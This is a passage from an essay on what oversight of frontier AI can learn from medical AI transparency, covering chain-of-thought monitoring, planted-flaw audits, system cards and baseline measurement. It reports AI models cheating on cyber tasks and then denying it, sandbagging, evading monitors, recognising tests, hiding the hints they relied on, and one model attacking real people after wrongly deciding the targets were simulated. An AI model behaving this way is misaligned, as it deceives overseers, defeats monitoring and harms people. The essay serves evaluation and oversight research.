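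A practical advantage of verification over bedside explanation is that it doesn't depend on a busy clinician spotting the error. The effect of requiring verification on patient harm is as untested as the effect of requiring explanations. Regulators could measure it by introducing the requirement at different times in different hospitals, as ONC could have done with model cards.

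## What can the oversight of frontier AI learn from medicine?

People who oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can learn more from medicine about how to test transparency than about whether it works. Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians for years and have learned which kinds of study reveal that an explanation is useless. Those methods apply well to frontier AI, but the disappointing results apply less well because an expert auditing a language model has more time, different tools and often less independent evidence than a nurse responding to a sepsis alert.

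### Three kinds of transparency

Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by writing code and using other software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

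One proposal for overseeing frontier models is to read their chains of thought. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the text it writes to plan them. The closest clinical counterpart is a language model's written rationale for a diagnosis. But a rationale can be written after the answer, or by a different model, as in the dermatology experiments, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use it to work the answer out.

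Interpretability researchers inspect activations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. Heat maps and SHAP charts are the clinical counterpart, since software also calculates them from the model. Despite its name, interpretability research doesn't make a frontier model interpretable in the way that the National Early Warning Score is, because nobody can follow the model's whole calculation.

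Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. These resemble model cards, but they cover general dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a model card for a sepsis alert covers one use.

### What the written steps leave out

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by adding to the question a clue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its steps never mention the clue, the steps have left out something that influenced the answer.

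*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4, although a reader would see 0.8 as a step towards the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often mentioned a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

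The hint's difficulty makes a big difference. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on difficult science questions that each model could usually answer unaided. Some hints stated the wrong answer in the text around the question. The researchers measured hidden influence as how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer with no hint. This influence ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

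Other hints gave a rule that the model had to apply to find the hinted answer. For most models, the hidden influence then fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its steps nearly always mentioned them. This is probably because a model that can't do the computation in a single pass has to write it down. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the models that ignored a difficult hint were unable to work it out or were less likely to use it after reasoning openly.

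This is good news for monitoring, because a harmful plan presumably takes more working out than reading a label does. But the protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model Dhoot and colleagues tested, so a hint that forced those models to show their working might not force it to.

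AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in simulated tests. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that a chain of thought doesn't need to be faithful for most practical purposes, as long as a monitor can pick out what it needs to know, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. In OpenAI's tests, monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and longer chains were usually easier to monitor. Clinical explanations should be tested the same way, by comparing oversight that uses the explanation with oversight that uses only the model's output. Heat maps have mostly failed that test, although chains of thought passed it for the models OpenAI examined.

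### Plant errors to test the overseers

The medical evidence for this lesson is strong, because experiments with deliberately wrong advice exposed problems that studies of trust or overall accuracy had missed.

An AI monitor's routine figures can hide its failures too. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of an agent's 10,000 work sessions, and staff confirm a real problem in 40 of them. That 80% confirmation rate doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. If staff then slip in 100 sessions with known problems and the monitor flags 70, it is missing about 30%, give or take nine points. The number of problem sessions among the original 10,000 is then probably nearer 57 than 40.

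AISI checked a monitor that detects cheating against examples people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed, and it treats the monitor's count as a minimum. Developers could also test the staff who review what monitors flag, whose job is the closest in frontier AI to that of a clinician receiving alerts.

Researchers can also plant flaws in the models. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret objective, and test whether a particular tool helps auditors find it more often. AISI used such a game in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools for reading a model's activations clearly helped auditors in earlier games.

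Karvonen and colleagues then tried three of these tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two values that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts.

The researchers gave an AI auditor the original conversation and a proposed change like this one, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Some auditors could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for any of the three companies' models used as auditors. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included the cause for only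 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. Rudin made a similar criticism of saliency maps.

Predicting the effect of a small change to a prompt is a different task from finding a dangerous flaw, and the main tests used fairly small models. Still, an auditor who finds eight of ten planted flaws shouldn't expect to find eight of ten real ones. Planted flaws are more useful for showing that a method is useless than for showing that it works.

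An auditor can also run an experiment instead of predicting what a model will do, as the medical students who audited the COVID-19 models did when they swapped text labels between X-rays. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at about one or two dollars, whereas a nurse can't easily repeat a patient's care under different conditions.

### Don't take a plausible rationale for a faithful one

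The evidence for this lesson is strong in both fields. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities that people often confuse: whether an explanation seems sensible, whether it reflects the model's computation, and whether it helps the reader do something. The insulin researchers added medical knowledge, which made the explanations seem more sensible but perhaps no truer to the model's computation.

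Frontier models also give unreliable accounts of their own behaviour. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. In simulated reruns, the model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's written justification would have let the attack through.

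*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought resembles a person thinking aloud, so readers come to see the system as capable of judgment. Readers defer to the system when they also believe it knows more than they do. Seeming capable of judgment isn't enough, since plenty of people can think and we still wouldn't ask them to calculate a drug dose.

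Their main clinical example is a study in which some explanations contradicted established medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The doctors in the insulin experiment instead seemed to become suspicious of nonsense reasons.

Lack and colleagues want to discourage developers from having models give users reasons, though they accept that a chain of thought can improve accuracy and help with moderation. But their paper reports no experiment, and the clinical results are more mixed than their recommendation suggests. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, although that may be because the advice itself was better. Doctors may also see only a summary of the chain of thought, written by a smaller model, so evidence about developers' monitors doesn't show that the summary helps doctors.

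### Write documents for the people who will read them

The lesson about writing with particular readers in mind has weaker support and rests mostly on common sense. ONC repealed its model card rule partly because it believed that clinicians weren't using the cards, but nobody published a count of how many were.

System cards and risk reports have at least some outside readers. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, runs from page 17 to at least page 83. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions and their conclusions didn't change. They worked only from the report, and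 reviewers who do that can check only what the developer has chosen to include.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, says that much of the material has to be included in case something goes wrong but looks exactly as expected, and tries to skip it. Yet figures that readers need can be missing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 for not making clear how often the model recognised that it was in a test, and for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

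An outside evaluator needs those two figures to decide how far to trust the rest of the card. A hospital that wants the model to summarise patients' notes needs to know how often it leaves out an allergy, which a system card may not cover. One could test a card by giving it to 20 people from each group, asking them questions that it ought to answer, and counting the correct replies. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

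### Record outcomes before a rule begins

The argument for collecting baseline data before a rule takes effect is strong, but medicine mostly offers an example of failing to do so. ONC had no figures on harm or hospitals' behaviour from before its rule, so nobody could tell what the model cards had changed.

The UK still has time to do better. In September 2026, the prime minister committed the country to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements, but that this work could later inform formal standards. AISI's monitoring results show why early measurements help. The jump from six-minute to 40-minute maths problems is visible only because earlier models were tested too.

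Catastrophes are too rare for regulators to judge a transparency rule by counting them. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year and the rule halved it, a decade would pass without one about 82% of the time without the rule and about 90% of the time with it, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence that the rule had worked. Regulators would have to record more common things, such as confirmed incidents per 1,000 agent sessions, the share of planted problems that monitors catch, and how long staff take to discover a real problem.

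Incident counts can mislead, as hospital error reports can, because a better monitor finds more incidents. Developers could run the old monitor silently alongside the new one, as researchers did with the two versions of Epic's sepsis model. If the old monitor also finds more incidents than it used to, the AI models being monitored have probably got worse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Clinicians can check an AI's output against evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can look at the patient, and will often learn within a day or two whether the alert was right. Someone reading a frontier model's chain of thought may have only the model's words and a log of its actions, and an auditor who wrongly clears a model may not find out for months, if at all.

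Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 non-experts whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they rated these the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, unless the explanation seemed flawed. Overseers of frontier AI should therefore have something to check besides the model's own account, such as test results for code it wrote, and may need a reminder to look at it.

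Frontier models may also recognise when they are being tested. When Mass General Brigham ran Epic's model silently, it could assume that the scores would be the same in real use, because the model could not tell the difference. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Anthropic used a narrower measure and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a choice it made, according to cheema.

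Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about a frontier model than about a sepsis alert. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, and the attack on real people shows why. Tests with planted errors have the same difficulty, because the monitor is often a frontier model itself and might notice that a session looks staged.

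Most clinical tools do one task, whereas a frontier model may both write code and answer medical questions. Lack and colleagues warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task, citing a model that detects pneumonia well but may fail on rarer diseases. A monitor that works on coding tasks needs testing again on other kinds of work.

Interpretability may help auditors more than it helps clinicians. A doctor has minutes to judge one piece of advice, while an auditor can spend days on thousands of outputs, form a theory and test it by changing the input. Finding one serious fault justifies the effort. Medicine's best results from looking inside models came from this kind of work on the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, so the failure of heat maps at the bedside is a poor reason to give up on interpretability for audits. But staff who work through a daily queue of flagged sessions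 are much more like nurses answering alerts, so the bedside experiments are a better guide to whether interpretability would help them.
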